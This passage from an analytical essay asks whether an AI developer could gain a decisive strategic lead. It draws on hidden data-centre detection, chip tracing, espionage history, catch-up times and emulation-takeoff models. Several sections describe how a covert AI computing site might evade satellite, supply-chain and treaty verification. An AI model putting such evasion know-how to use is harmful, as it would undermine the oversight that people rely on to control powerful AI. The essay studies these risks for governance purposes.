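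Four out of five of Epoch's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but an estimate can be badly wrong if the researchers misidentify the type of cooling. They once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated a power use of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch also misses many sites, and estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missed. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to spot because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one can house tens of thousands of chips.

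A satellite image also can't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but names Google DeepMind only as a speculative user. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure could be from about 170 to 330 megawatts. A developer could add 90 megawatts of equipment at such a site and stay within the usual margin of error.

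### How long a hidden site could last

Researchers who study how to enforce an international agreement on AI have looked at whether a state could hide a data centre, often using 100,000 H100-equivalents as their test case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this many H100s would need about 130 megawatts, and notes that some naval reactors produce that much, so a state could perhaps generate the power covertly. The newer chips in Colossus 2 would do the same work with about 85 megawatts, which is below the size at which Epoch expects to find most sites. At Epoch's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, an 85-megawatt site would cost about $3.2 billion, less than half of what SSI has raised.

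The builder would also need chips that nobody was tracking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The paper concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but nobody can rule it out.

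Putting the site under the sea would hide its cooling equipment from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers this feasible for 100,000 H100-equivalents only under demanding conditions. Heat would rarely give away a working site outside very shallow or calm water. The site would be easiest to detect before it starts running, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. For sites on land, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking suppliers' records and encouraging whistleblowers. It also suggests that inspectors be suspicious of an AI company that claims to use $1 billion of computing for weather simulations.

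Suppose that satellite analysts, chip suppliers, power companies, foreign spies and the site's own staff each have an independent 10% chance per year of exposing a secret site. The site then has a 59% chance of staying hidden for a year, and after about 16 months it is more likely than not to have been exposed. The leader in the earlier thirty-month example had to stay hidden for eighteen months. Its chance of doing so would be 45%, or 80% if each source had a 3% chance per year of exposing it.

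These percentages are invented, and the real risk would be highest during construction. The risk also depends on who is looking. A rival company can read permits and buy satellite images, but it can't legally intercept letters or inspect buildings, so a firm hiding only from other firms should stay hidden longer than these figures suggest. A government that wants to know what the firm is doing has many more ways to find out.

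The test case, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, may soon be too small to matter. Chips are becoming about 1.6 times as efficient each year, which makes a given amount of computing easier to hide, but the largest projects are growing too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, in which case the hidden site would have 4% as much computing power.

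### An advance on existing computers

A developer that already owns a large, well-known data centre may not need a hidden one. Suppose its researchers find a way to get four times as much training out of the same chips. A site with 200,000 chips can now do what used to take 800,000. The developer places no orders and applies for no permits, and its cooling fans run as before. In Shulman's growth equation, the advance raises e while h, the hardware, stays the same.

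This kind of advance leaves almost none of the traces that intelligence officers followed after 1945. Only the people who know about it, or what the developer does with the results, can reveal it. That may change if the next stage needs more hardware, as SSI's did.

An idea that fits in a few pages is also easier to steal than a factory. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department says he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

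Ding began uploading files about Google's supercomputers in May 2022. Google found the uploads only in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. Everybody already knew that Google had these supercomputers, so the only secret he took was part of the method, and anyone using his files would still have had to buy or make the chips. But he went undetected for about nineteen months, slightly longer than the leader in the example has to stay hidden. One conviction can't show how common such thefts are, because undetected thieves are never prosecuted.

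Stricter controls would help. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the rules the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, adopted after Edward Snowden leaked its documents in 2013. Two people must approve high-risk tasks, and the agency watches its staff for unusual behaviour. Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, isolated its staff even more. Klaus Fuchs, who worked there, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before its first test. The Soviets couldn't be sure the description was reliable, so they checked everything themselves.

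### What secrecy costs the project

Controls like these slow down honest employees as well as spies. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who had run a research laboratory, argues that they do more harm by lowering the quality of the work. He accepts that openness gives information to an adversary, but thinks that in a long peacetime rivalry an open society gains more from it than its adversaries do.

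His argument begins with how people correct mistakes. Ordinary errors are easy to fix because no one powerful objects. Other errors are "cherished" because a senior person's reputation, budget or political position depends on them. In open science, outsiders attack such errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the same dispute becomes a struggle for influence, which the better-connected side usually wins. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because an inventor whose superiors aren't interested normally has to persuade people elsewhere first, and in a secret project he can't.

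Kantrowitz thought this mattered less for small advances, which people can largely plan, than for large ones that need research and invention. So secrecy should hurt a leader less if its next stage is mainly buying more computers than if it still has to discover something.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts people gradually. When employees see colleagues use it to hide waste or win promotion without being punished, they do the same. He thought secrecy can still work in an emergency because scientists who join a new wartime organisation bring the habits of open research with them, and the war may end before they lose those habits. He was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with an old and well-developed system of secrecy.

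Kantrowitz gives little evidence for this, but one of his examples is good. Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the NSA, objected to open research on codes because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if a handful of mathematicians working in the open could find things that foreign secret agencies would miss, they could also find things that the NSA had missed. The German navy's Enigma investigators might have benefited from that kind of criticism.

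Many organisations have kept secrets for decades without falling apart, which is hard to reconcile with steady decay. The NSA dates from 1952, and Renaissance has traded in secret since the 1980s. Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, was more than fifty years old when its mathematicians worked out public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. They did this in the early 1970s, a few years before American academics published the same ideas. However, GCHQ did little with the discovery and didn't reveal it until 1997, by which time people outside had built much of the internet's security on public-key encryption. The agency's mathematicians could still invent, but it seems to have been slow to see how useful the invention was.

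Neither side has good data, because secret organisations can hide their failures. A leader mainly needs to know whether the burden of secrecy grows every year. If it does, the project has a deadline rather than just slower stages, though probably not a tight deadline if the next stage takes only thirty months.

Renaissance also has a check that many secret projects lack. Its traders find out every day whether their predictions make money, so holding on to a wrong idea soon costs them money. A firm that develops a product in secret faces a similar test when it starts selling. A leader that neither sells nor publishes has to rely on its own tests. These may be good enough for emulated engineers, since a bridge design either meets its specifications or doesn't, but they are less reliable when success is hard to measure.

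Kokotajlo thinks AI safety is such a case. In 2019 he argued that a company could hoard its discoveries and pull ahead. In his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argued that if a company automated its own research in secret, a few employees would have to judge whether its systems were under control, while most of the world's experts wouldn't know there was anything to judge. Those employees would be working for executives with strong reasons to want good news. He also objected that a handful of people would gain enormous power before anyone outside could hold them to account.

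His concern about control is similar to Kantrowitz's about cherished errors, but it doesn't depend on slow corruption, since a talented new team can misjudge a dangerous system in its first month. He wants the public to know what the most advanced systems can do. A developer that followed this advice would reveal that its system exists but could still keep its design and methods secret.

A project that wanted to keep both could show its work to a few outside reviewers who promised not to talk. If each reviewer had a 5% chance of telling somebody, the same invented figure used for the billionaires in the earlier example, the risk of a leak with ten reviewers would be 40%.

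## How quickly do rivals catch up once they know it works?

If one of those ten reviewers talks, the leader doesn't lose its lead that day. It still has however long its rivals need to produce something equivalent. The earlier thirty-month example gave them twelve months, without asking how they would spend the time. A rival has to get through five kinds of work:

| Part of catch-up time | What the rival does | What makes it shorter |
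|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears that the technology works, and believes it | A public demonstration |
| Deciding | Finds a sponsor and commits the money | Confidence that the money won't be wasted |
| Finding the method | Works out how to do it | Spies, publications, recruits, earlier research of its own |
| Gathering inputs | Obtains materials, machines and skilled people | Open markets and existing stocks |
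| Building | Makes a version that works as well as the leader's | Experience of making similar things |

Suppose these take one, two, four, three and two months. They add up to twelve, but a rival that orders its materials during the four months it spends looking for the method can finish in nine. Stealing a secret saves less time when the rival is also short of something else. If a spy gave this rival the method, it would finish only one month sooner, not four, because it would still have to wait three months for the materials.

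### What the news alone is worth

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts the fact that atomic weapons were feasible among the project's most important secrets. Before 1945, governments didn't know the cost of a bomb to within a factor of ten, or whether building one would take years or decades. Ord compares their position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A government that stopped too early would lose everything it had spent.

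A sponsor deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a technology worth $50 billion needs a chance of success above 20% to expect a profit. If he thinks the chance is 10%, he won't fund it. News that somebody else has succeeded may raise his estimate to 60%, which gives the same project an expected profit of $20 billion.

News of a rival's success also changes what a sponsor learns from his own failures. Suppose there are five possible routes to the technology, and he gives each an independent 10% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 41%. If his engineers try three and all fail, the chance that at least one of the other two works is only 19%, and he will probably give up. But if he knows that a competitor has succeeded by one of the five, each failure makes the remaining routes look better. After three failures he is certain that at least one of the last two works, and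 each has a 53% chance, so he has reason to keep searching.

A written argument that something is feasible has much less effect than a demonstration. In 1941 British scientists concluded in the MAUD report that an atomic bomb was practical, and Britain sent a copy to the United States. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and he took the results directly to other American physicists. The United States made its major commitment only after his visit, and Ord calculates that it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the three before.

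The MAUD report also underestimated the cost of a plant to make uranium bombs. It estimated $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times that. A rival that has seen the finished technology and knows what the leader spent can budget more accurately.

### How long firms take to copy

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast industrial information leaks, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

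Rivals learn less from news of a decision to develop a technology than from learning that it works, because the project may still fail. Engineers probably leak some of this news. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) explains that much of the know-how engineers need is too specialised to have been published. Working it out again is slow and expensive, so they have good reason to ask other specialists, and the people most likely to know often work for a competitor.

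A leak only gives rivals an opportunity to imitate a product, and the imitation itself takes more time and money, according to *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004). Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner had measured how much in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, as Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For each product, they compared what the innovator and an imitator spent, including research, factories and starting up sales, and how long each took from the start of research to the first sale.

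Imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation on average and took about 70% as long, but both varied widely. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than all of it. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield attributes this mainly to know-how that the innovator had built up by making related products and that patents don't disclose. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the 48 products, so for those the researchers relied on the innovating firm's estimate.

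Patents didn't slow imitators much. They raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and 60% of the successful patented products had imitators within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying quicker and cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

These results suggest why it matters when rivals start. If a product took four years to develop, a rival that waits until it goes on sale and then works at the average pace will finish about 34 months after the leader. A rival that hears of the project after 15 months, starts at once and works at the same pace would finish about one month after the leader. The second estimate is too optimistic for the rival, since most of the imitators in the study had a finished product to look at. The comparison still shows how much time a leader gains if its competitors hear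 about the project but don't believe in it.

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first commercial sale and the arrival of competitors for 46 major new products. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and some of it to growing markets.

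The later figure, 3.4 years, fits Mansfield's reasonably well. If copying a product that took four years to develop takes 34 months, competitors have about seven months to notice it and decide to copy it, although the two studies cover different products. Neither study measures how fast firms copy today. Both cover products that firms were selling openly, and some competitors may have begun their own research before the first sale.

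Even published knowledge takes years to come into use. In the 2006 version of their paper, Adams and colleagues measured how long American firms took to cite each other's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for patented technology. Citations are an imperfect measure, because a firm may use an idea well before it publishes anything that cites it.

The delay can be much longer if a technology needs practised workers. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, studied three nineteenth-century industries in which inventors kept making high profits while freely sharing what they knew with competitors. Older, worse technology still survived alongside the new for a decade or more, commonly because few people could build, install, run and maintain the new machines.

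Some rivals are also better at copying. Mansfield found in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* that Japanese firms developed new products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they were building on technology from outside the firm. A leader that uses its own research experience to estimate how long rivals will take to catch up may therefore overestimate the time.

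### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union had learned of the American bomb project by 1942 from its spies and from Flerov's inference about the missing papers, but it had not decided to compete seriously. According to Ord, its own project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943.

On 6 August 1945 President Truman announced that the United States had destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. His statement gave the bomb's explosive power, more than 20,000 tons of TNT, along with the project's cost of $2 billion and its peak workforce of 125,000. Truman called the project "the greatest scientific gamble in history", but his announcement removed most of that gamble for other countries by confirming that a bomb could be built. Two weeks later Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash programme.

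Less than a week after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, commissioned it because thousands of people were about to go home and start talking. They could discuss what was in the report, but revealing anything else would put them in prison. The report described how to separate uranium isotopes, build reactors and make plutonium, but omitted implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts.

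*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the Soviet spies, quotes the historian Michael Gordin's view that the Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of engineers who were new to the subject. The first edition also had one sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to keep this secret and deleted the sentence from the second edition. Ord says that Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, and the missing sentence showed them that the problem was important.

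Spies supplied what the Smyth Report left out. Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but together they sent about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two people independently sent the implosion design, which reassured Soviet scientists that it wasn't a trick. The scientists had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, so they copied the American plutonium bomb instead of trying a design of their own. Their copy exploded on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

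The Soviet Union spent most of those four years gathering materials and building. It was short of uranium, partly because the United States and Britain had gained control of about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, thought uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. Even so, that reactor didn't start until June 1948, and it took another year to produce enough plutonium for a bomb.

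Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate. Richard Rhodes, whose histories he draws on, says two, mainly because the Soviets heard in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. Without spies, they would have learned this in August 1945. David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies by 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of two to three years. Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, since Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that it gave them a great deal of certainty.

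Rhodes's reason is not very convincing by itself. A project with 20 scientists could do little with the idea of plutonium in 1943, and the Smyth Report published it in 1945. Later events support Holloway's estimate better. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, lighter and more powerful than the copy. If it had waited for that design, it would have tested its first bomb about two years later than it did. It might have finished the design sooner without a copy to work on, so two years is probably near the upper end.

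American forecasts varied widely beforehand. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior science administrators, warned that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty, largely because he expected it to lack uranium. In 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this forecast on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and Truman told the public about it on the 23rd.

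Bush and Conant based their estimate on the quality of Soviet science and industry, and they were nearly right. Groves relied on a shortage of uranium ore, but a determined state could find poorer ore, mine it at great expense and take some of what it needed from Germany.

### Longer and shorter races

Every country learned that an atomic bomb was possible on the day Hiroshima was bombed, but other countries took very different lengths of time to build one. The decision dates below are the ones usually given, although France decided more gradually than a single date suggests.

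| Country | Decision to build a bomb | First test | From Hiroshima to decision | From decision to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 1 year 5 months | 5 years 9 months |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 9 years 4 months | 5 years 2 months |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 5 months | 9 years 9 months |

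France spent most of its fifteen years deciding whether to build a bomb. China's communist government took power only in 1949, so it could hardly have decided much sooner, and it then had to build much of the necessary industry. Britain knew the most about the method because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took longer than the Soviet Union once it had decided. It was nearly bankrupt and gave the project far fewer people. Among competent rivals, money and priority seem to matter at least as much as secrets.

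Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six strategic technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The second country was behind by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person into space, 4 for the intercontinental missile, and 60 for the missile with several independently aimed warheads. Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years comes from these gaps.

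Some of these figures depend on what counts as equivalent. Nine months after the first American fusion bomb test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion but got most of its power from fission. It first tested a true fusion bomb in 1955. The one-month gap in human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth with Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute suborbital flight. The United States first put someone into orbit ten months after Gagarin's flight.

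The shortest gaps also involved no copying. Both countries had been developing rockets for years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. An American army team had most of a suitable rocket ready but no permission to launch a satellite with it. It got permission in November and succeeded 84 days later. Sputnik ended the American argument over whether to hurry, but the Americans learned nothing useful from it about how to build a satellite.

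Bostrom suggests that followers can also be too far behind to benefit from what they see. China was making silk by about 3000 BC, and the Romans bought it at high prices without learning how to make it. Byzantium began producing its own only in the sixth century. The Romans had plenty of samples and a strong commercial motive, but they had no silkworms and nobody who knew how to raise them.

### Public-key encryption and extreme ultraviolet

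A leader can keep secret both that a technology works and how it works, and still lose its lead, as GCHQ did with public-key encryption. James Ellis, one of its staff, had shown by 1970 that it was possible in principle, but neither he nor his colleagues, who looked for three years, could find a practical method. In the autumn of 1973 they described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined, and he solved it in an evening. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method soon afterwards.

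GCHQ told only its American counterpart, and nothing reached the public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method like Williamson's in 1976, along with the general idea of a public-key system. By the spring of 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had a version of Cocks's method. Outsiders were about three and a half years behind Cocks, even without proof that anyone had succeeded.

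The academics didn't need proof that it would work, because trying was cheap. A few of them could work on the problem with paper and a little computer time, so no sponsor had to risk a fortune. The growth of computer networks had also made the problem more interesting. The idea of the atomic bomb, though not the bomb itself, arose in a similar way. Barak's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) notes that many scientists in different countries thought of it independently once they knew about fission. It also argues that the cost of a new advance falls steeply over time, so that what was impossible becomes inevitable. If that is right, catching up gets cheaper every year, even for rivals who learn nothing from the leader.

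Rivals have found it much harder to copy the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, making the tin emit light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machine directs it with extremely smooth mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Rivals have long known that the technology works. Researchers published much of the physics in the 1980s and 1990s, ASML delivered prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers were using the machines for mass production by 2019. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, which had led the market for earlier machines, also worked on extreme ultraviolet but gave up.

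Tacit knowledge, which is skill that people and organisations have but that documents don't convey, partly protects ASML. An engineer may know from long practice which tiny vibration will spoil a chip, but be unable to write down how he knows. The supply chain also protects the company. One machine has more than 100,000 parts, and a rival that understood the whole design would still need a supplier able to make components such as the mirrors.

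China has the strongest motive to copy the machine, because the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell one there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip, and the team was having trouble especially with the optics. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A 2030 date would be about eleven years after chipmakers first showed that the machines could work in mass production.

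China has made progress mainly by hiring people who had the skill, and its main obstacle has been the part that another supplier makes. Both facts are consistent with knowledge of the method being held more by people and suppliers than in documents. However, China's case isn't quite comparable to ordinary catch-up, because export controls prevent Chinese engineers from buying a complete machine and taking it apart.

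Like the encryption method, a finished brain emulation would be easy to copy. But a rival without the file would have to scan a brain, and the leader's scanner, like the chip machine, might depend on craftsmen and suppliers that nobody else has.

### How far behind AI developers are

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning and didn't publish the training method. But it said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results, and it showed that scores rose with more training or more time to think. In January 2025, four months after the preview, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the full version of o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and published an explanation of how it had trained the model.

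DeepSeek was unusually well placed to catch up. It had published research on reinforcement learning for mathematics early in 2024, and it already had a strong model and the computers to train it. It could skip most of the work of noticing the advance, deciding to pursue it and gathering resources, so the four months show how long a very close rival needed to find and apply the method.

Broader comparisons show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trail the best models overall by about four months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Roughly speaking, evaluators count the months from when a closed model first reaches some level of performance to when an open one does.

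A gap like this doesn't measure how long a rival would take to catch up from scratch, because the open developers were already working on similar models and some of them may have used distillation. Their models may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work, in which case the real gap is longer. But the leader's nearest rival is often another company with closed models, which may be less than four months behind.

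Both estimates compare released models, so they leave out whatever developers are keeping in-house. The gap between the dates when two developers had equivalent models is

Development gap = gap between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Suppose the leader finishes a model, uses it privately for five months and then releases it. Four months later, an open-weight rival releases an equal model that it had finished a month earlier. The gap between the releases is four months, but the leader had its model eight months before the rival had an equal one. If the rival learned of the leader's model only when it was released, it took three months to catch up.

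Evaluators rarely know how long either developer held its model back. They also can't include a model its owner never releases, such as the one that wrote OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. Rivals who know what that model can do may already be trying to match it. If one succeeds but doesn't release its model, neither estimate will change.

How much a leak would shorten these gaps depends on what the leader has that its rivals lack. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying is most useful to a follower when the leader's advantage is a short abstract idea, like implosion. It is less useful if progress comes mainly from building larger systems, because a follower with the idea still has to pay for the computers. The essay adds that good researchers have a sense of which problems are worth pursuing, which a spy can't easily copy, so he might do better to persuade one of them to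 move.

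## Does the remaining lead last long enough to reach the next stage?

DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb. Even a four-month lead could be plenty if the leader only has to rent more computers to reach the next stage, but a leader that has to build an industry could need more than four years.

Start the clock when the leader makes its first sale or threat that outsiders can see. Let T be the time it then needs to reach the next stage, E the time until exposure, and C the rivals' catch-up time. The leader reaches the next stage before anyone has matched its present position if

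T < E + C

Suppose rivals take two months to learn what the technology can do and six more to catch up, which gives the leader eight months. If the leader can rent the hardware for the next stage within three months, it has five months left to use that hardware. If it has to build a data centre, which takes eighteen months, rivals will have caught up ten months before the building is ready.

A leader that misses the eight-month deadline may still reach the next stage first, because its rivals have only matched its old technology. If they also need a new data centre and start building it on the day of exposure, they will finish in month twenty, two months after the leader. Slow construction is most dangerous when a rival, such as a state or a cloud company, already owns enough computers, because it can start work on the next stage in month eight.

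### What ten times the hardware buys

In Shulman's equation, ds/dt = h × e(s), knowledge s grows at a rate equal to the amount of hardware h times e, the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The researchers look for ways to run emulations on less hardware, so e rises with s.

The simplest assumption is that e is proportional to s, so that e = cs for some constant c. Knowledge then grows exponentially, and

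doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (h × c)

With ten times the hardware, a project that doubled its knowledge every ten months would double it every month.

Shulman went further in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, claiming that steady doubling requires a very specific relation between e and s, and a different one for each amount of hardware. That is true only if the doubling time is chosen in advance, because with e = cs knowledge doubles steadily on any amount of hardware. He also claimed that ten times as much hardware as steady doubling requires would set off an immediate explosion. But in his equation, extra hardware shortens every doubling by the same factor, and whether each doubling is quicker than the one before depends only on e.

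The table compares three possible relations. In each, the first doubling would take ten months on the old hardware, and the leader has the five months left from the rental example.

| How e grows | First three doublings on the old hardware | Growth of knowledge in five months, old hardware | Growth in five months, ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square root of s | 10, 14 and 20 months | 1.5 times | 9 times |
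| In proportion to s | 10, 10 and 10 months | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| With the square of s | 10, 5 and 2.5 months | 1.3 times | Infinite after two months |

On the old hardware, which relation holds hardly matters, because five months is too short for much progress under any of them. With ten times as much hardware, it matters a great deal. An infinite result means only that the equation no longer describes anything real. Hanson expected efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude to come easily at first and then quickly become hard to find. If he was right, a project might start out as in the middle row but soon do worse than the top row.

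Shulman's idea of a threshold makes more sense if human researchers are also at work. Emulations add little to human research when hardware is scarce, but with enough hardware they immediately outnumber the human researchers, and the pace of research jumps.

### Whether rivals can buy the same advantage

Hanson objected that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman replied that the leader's money buys more research, and if so, Hanson's objection is weak. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and a human engineer costs $200,000. For $1 billion a year, the leader gets 50,000 engineers and a rival gets 5,000. A rival with good access to capital markets could match the leader by spending $10 billion a year, but would need $20 billion once the leader halved the cost of running an emulation.

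Hanson had a better objection, based on opportunity cost, which is the value an owner gives up by not putting something to its best alternative use. If clients would pay $200,000 a year for the emulated engineer, the firm gives up $200,000 for each year it keeps him for its own research. It might as well rent him out and hire a human. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices while others pay retail. Hanson replied that if supplying oneself at cost were such an advantage, firms would merge into conglomerates to exploit it, but real conglomerates usually suffer from clumsy internal pricing.

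Hanson's accounting is correct for a firm that sells openly. A firm that hides its emulations loses most of its customers. It can't rent out a million engineers at $200,000 each, so it gives up much less revenue by using them for its own research. After exposure, its research is still cheaper, because rivals pay human wages until they have a cheap emulation of their own.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

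Kokotajlo argued from history in 2019 that a lead could be decisive even in a gradual transition. He claimed that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. One of his examples is that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He assumed that the transition would be ten to a hundred times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. If a thirty-year lead was enough at the earlier pace, a three-year lead should be enough at ten times that pace, and a lead of under four months at a hundred times.

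Kokotajlo supported this with a simple model. Each project can use every published discovery plus the ones it has hoarded. The project with the largest hoard therefore discovers slightly more than its nearest rival, and its hoard grows faster, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He also assumed that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would stay much as they are. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

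Kokotajlo imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months partway through, and wrote that six months would then be worth 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. At the rates he gave, it would be worth 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his thirty-year standard only if progress were at least sixty times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

He found a more serious mistake himself and explains it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of discoveries that only the leader has, and a clock-time lead is how long a rival would need to reach the leader's present position. A leader with 300 hoarded ideas is three years ahead of rivals that gain 100 a year. If research then becomes ten times as fast and the hoard grows to 400, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and are less than five months behind.

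Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

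Kokotajlo's standard for domination can also be measured in ideas. A thirty-year lead at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is a three-year lead at 1,000 a year. To dominate, a leader with 300 ideas has to make its hoard ten times as large while its rivals are speeding up too. He considers this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

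His correction doesn't apply if the speed-up happens mainly inside the leader. If only the leader has cheap emulated researchers and rivals still gain 100 ideas a year, 400 hoarded ideas are a four-year lead. Shulman's project would be in this position until its design leaked or somebody matched it. Hanson doubted that AI would produce such a lopsided advantage. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from being tiny to dominating the world within a few weeks.

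Kokotajlo suggests a less extreme exception. He thinks it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. If research produced 1,000 ideas a year in total, the corporation would add 300 a year to its hoard and need nine years to get from 300 to 3,000. At 10,000 a year, it would need about eleven months. A 30% share therefore seems sufficient only near the top of his range of speeds, and only if rivals don't rediscover the corporation's secret ideas.

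One commenter thought Kokotajlo had conceded too much. If research goes ten times as fast but leaks come no more often than they do now, a leader can collect ten times as many ideas between leaks. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would outweigh his correction.

Secrecy also deprives rivals of ideas they could have improved. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) predicts that new records come more slowly where competitors hide their best solutions. Rivals who can't see the best solution have to refine a worse one of their own or try a larger leap past it. This should slow most of them, but a rival whose leap succeeds may overtake the leader.

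### How much a leader can sell unseen

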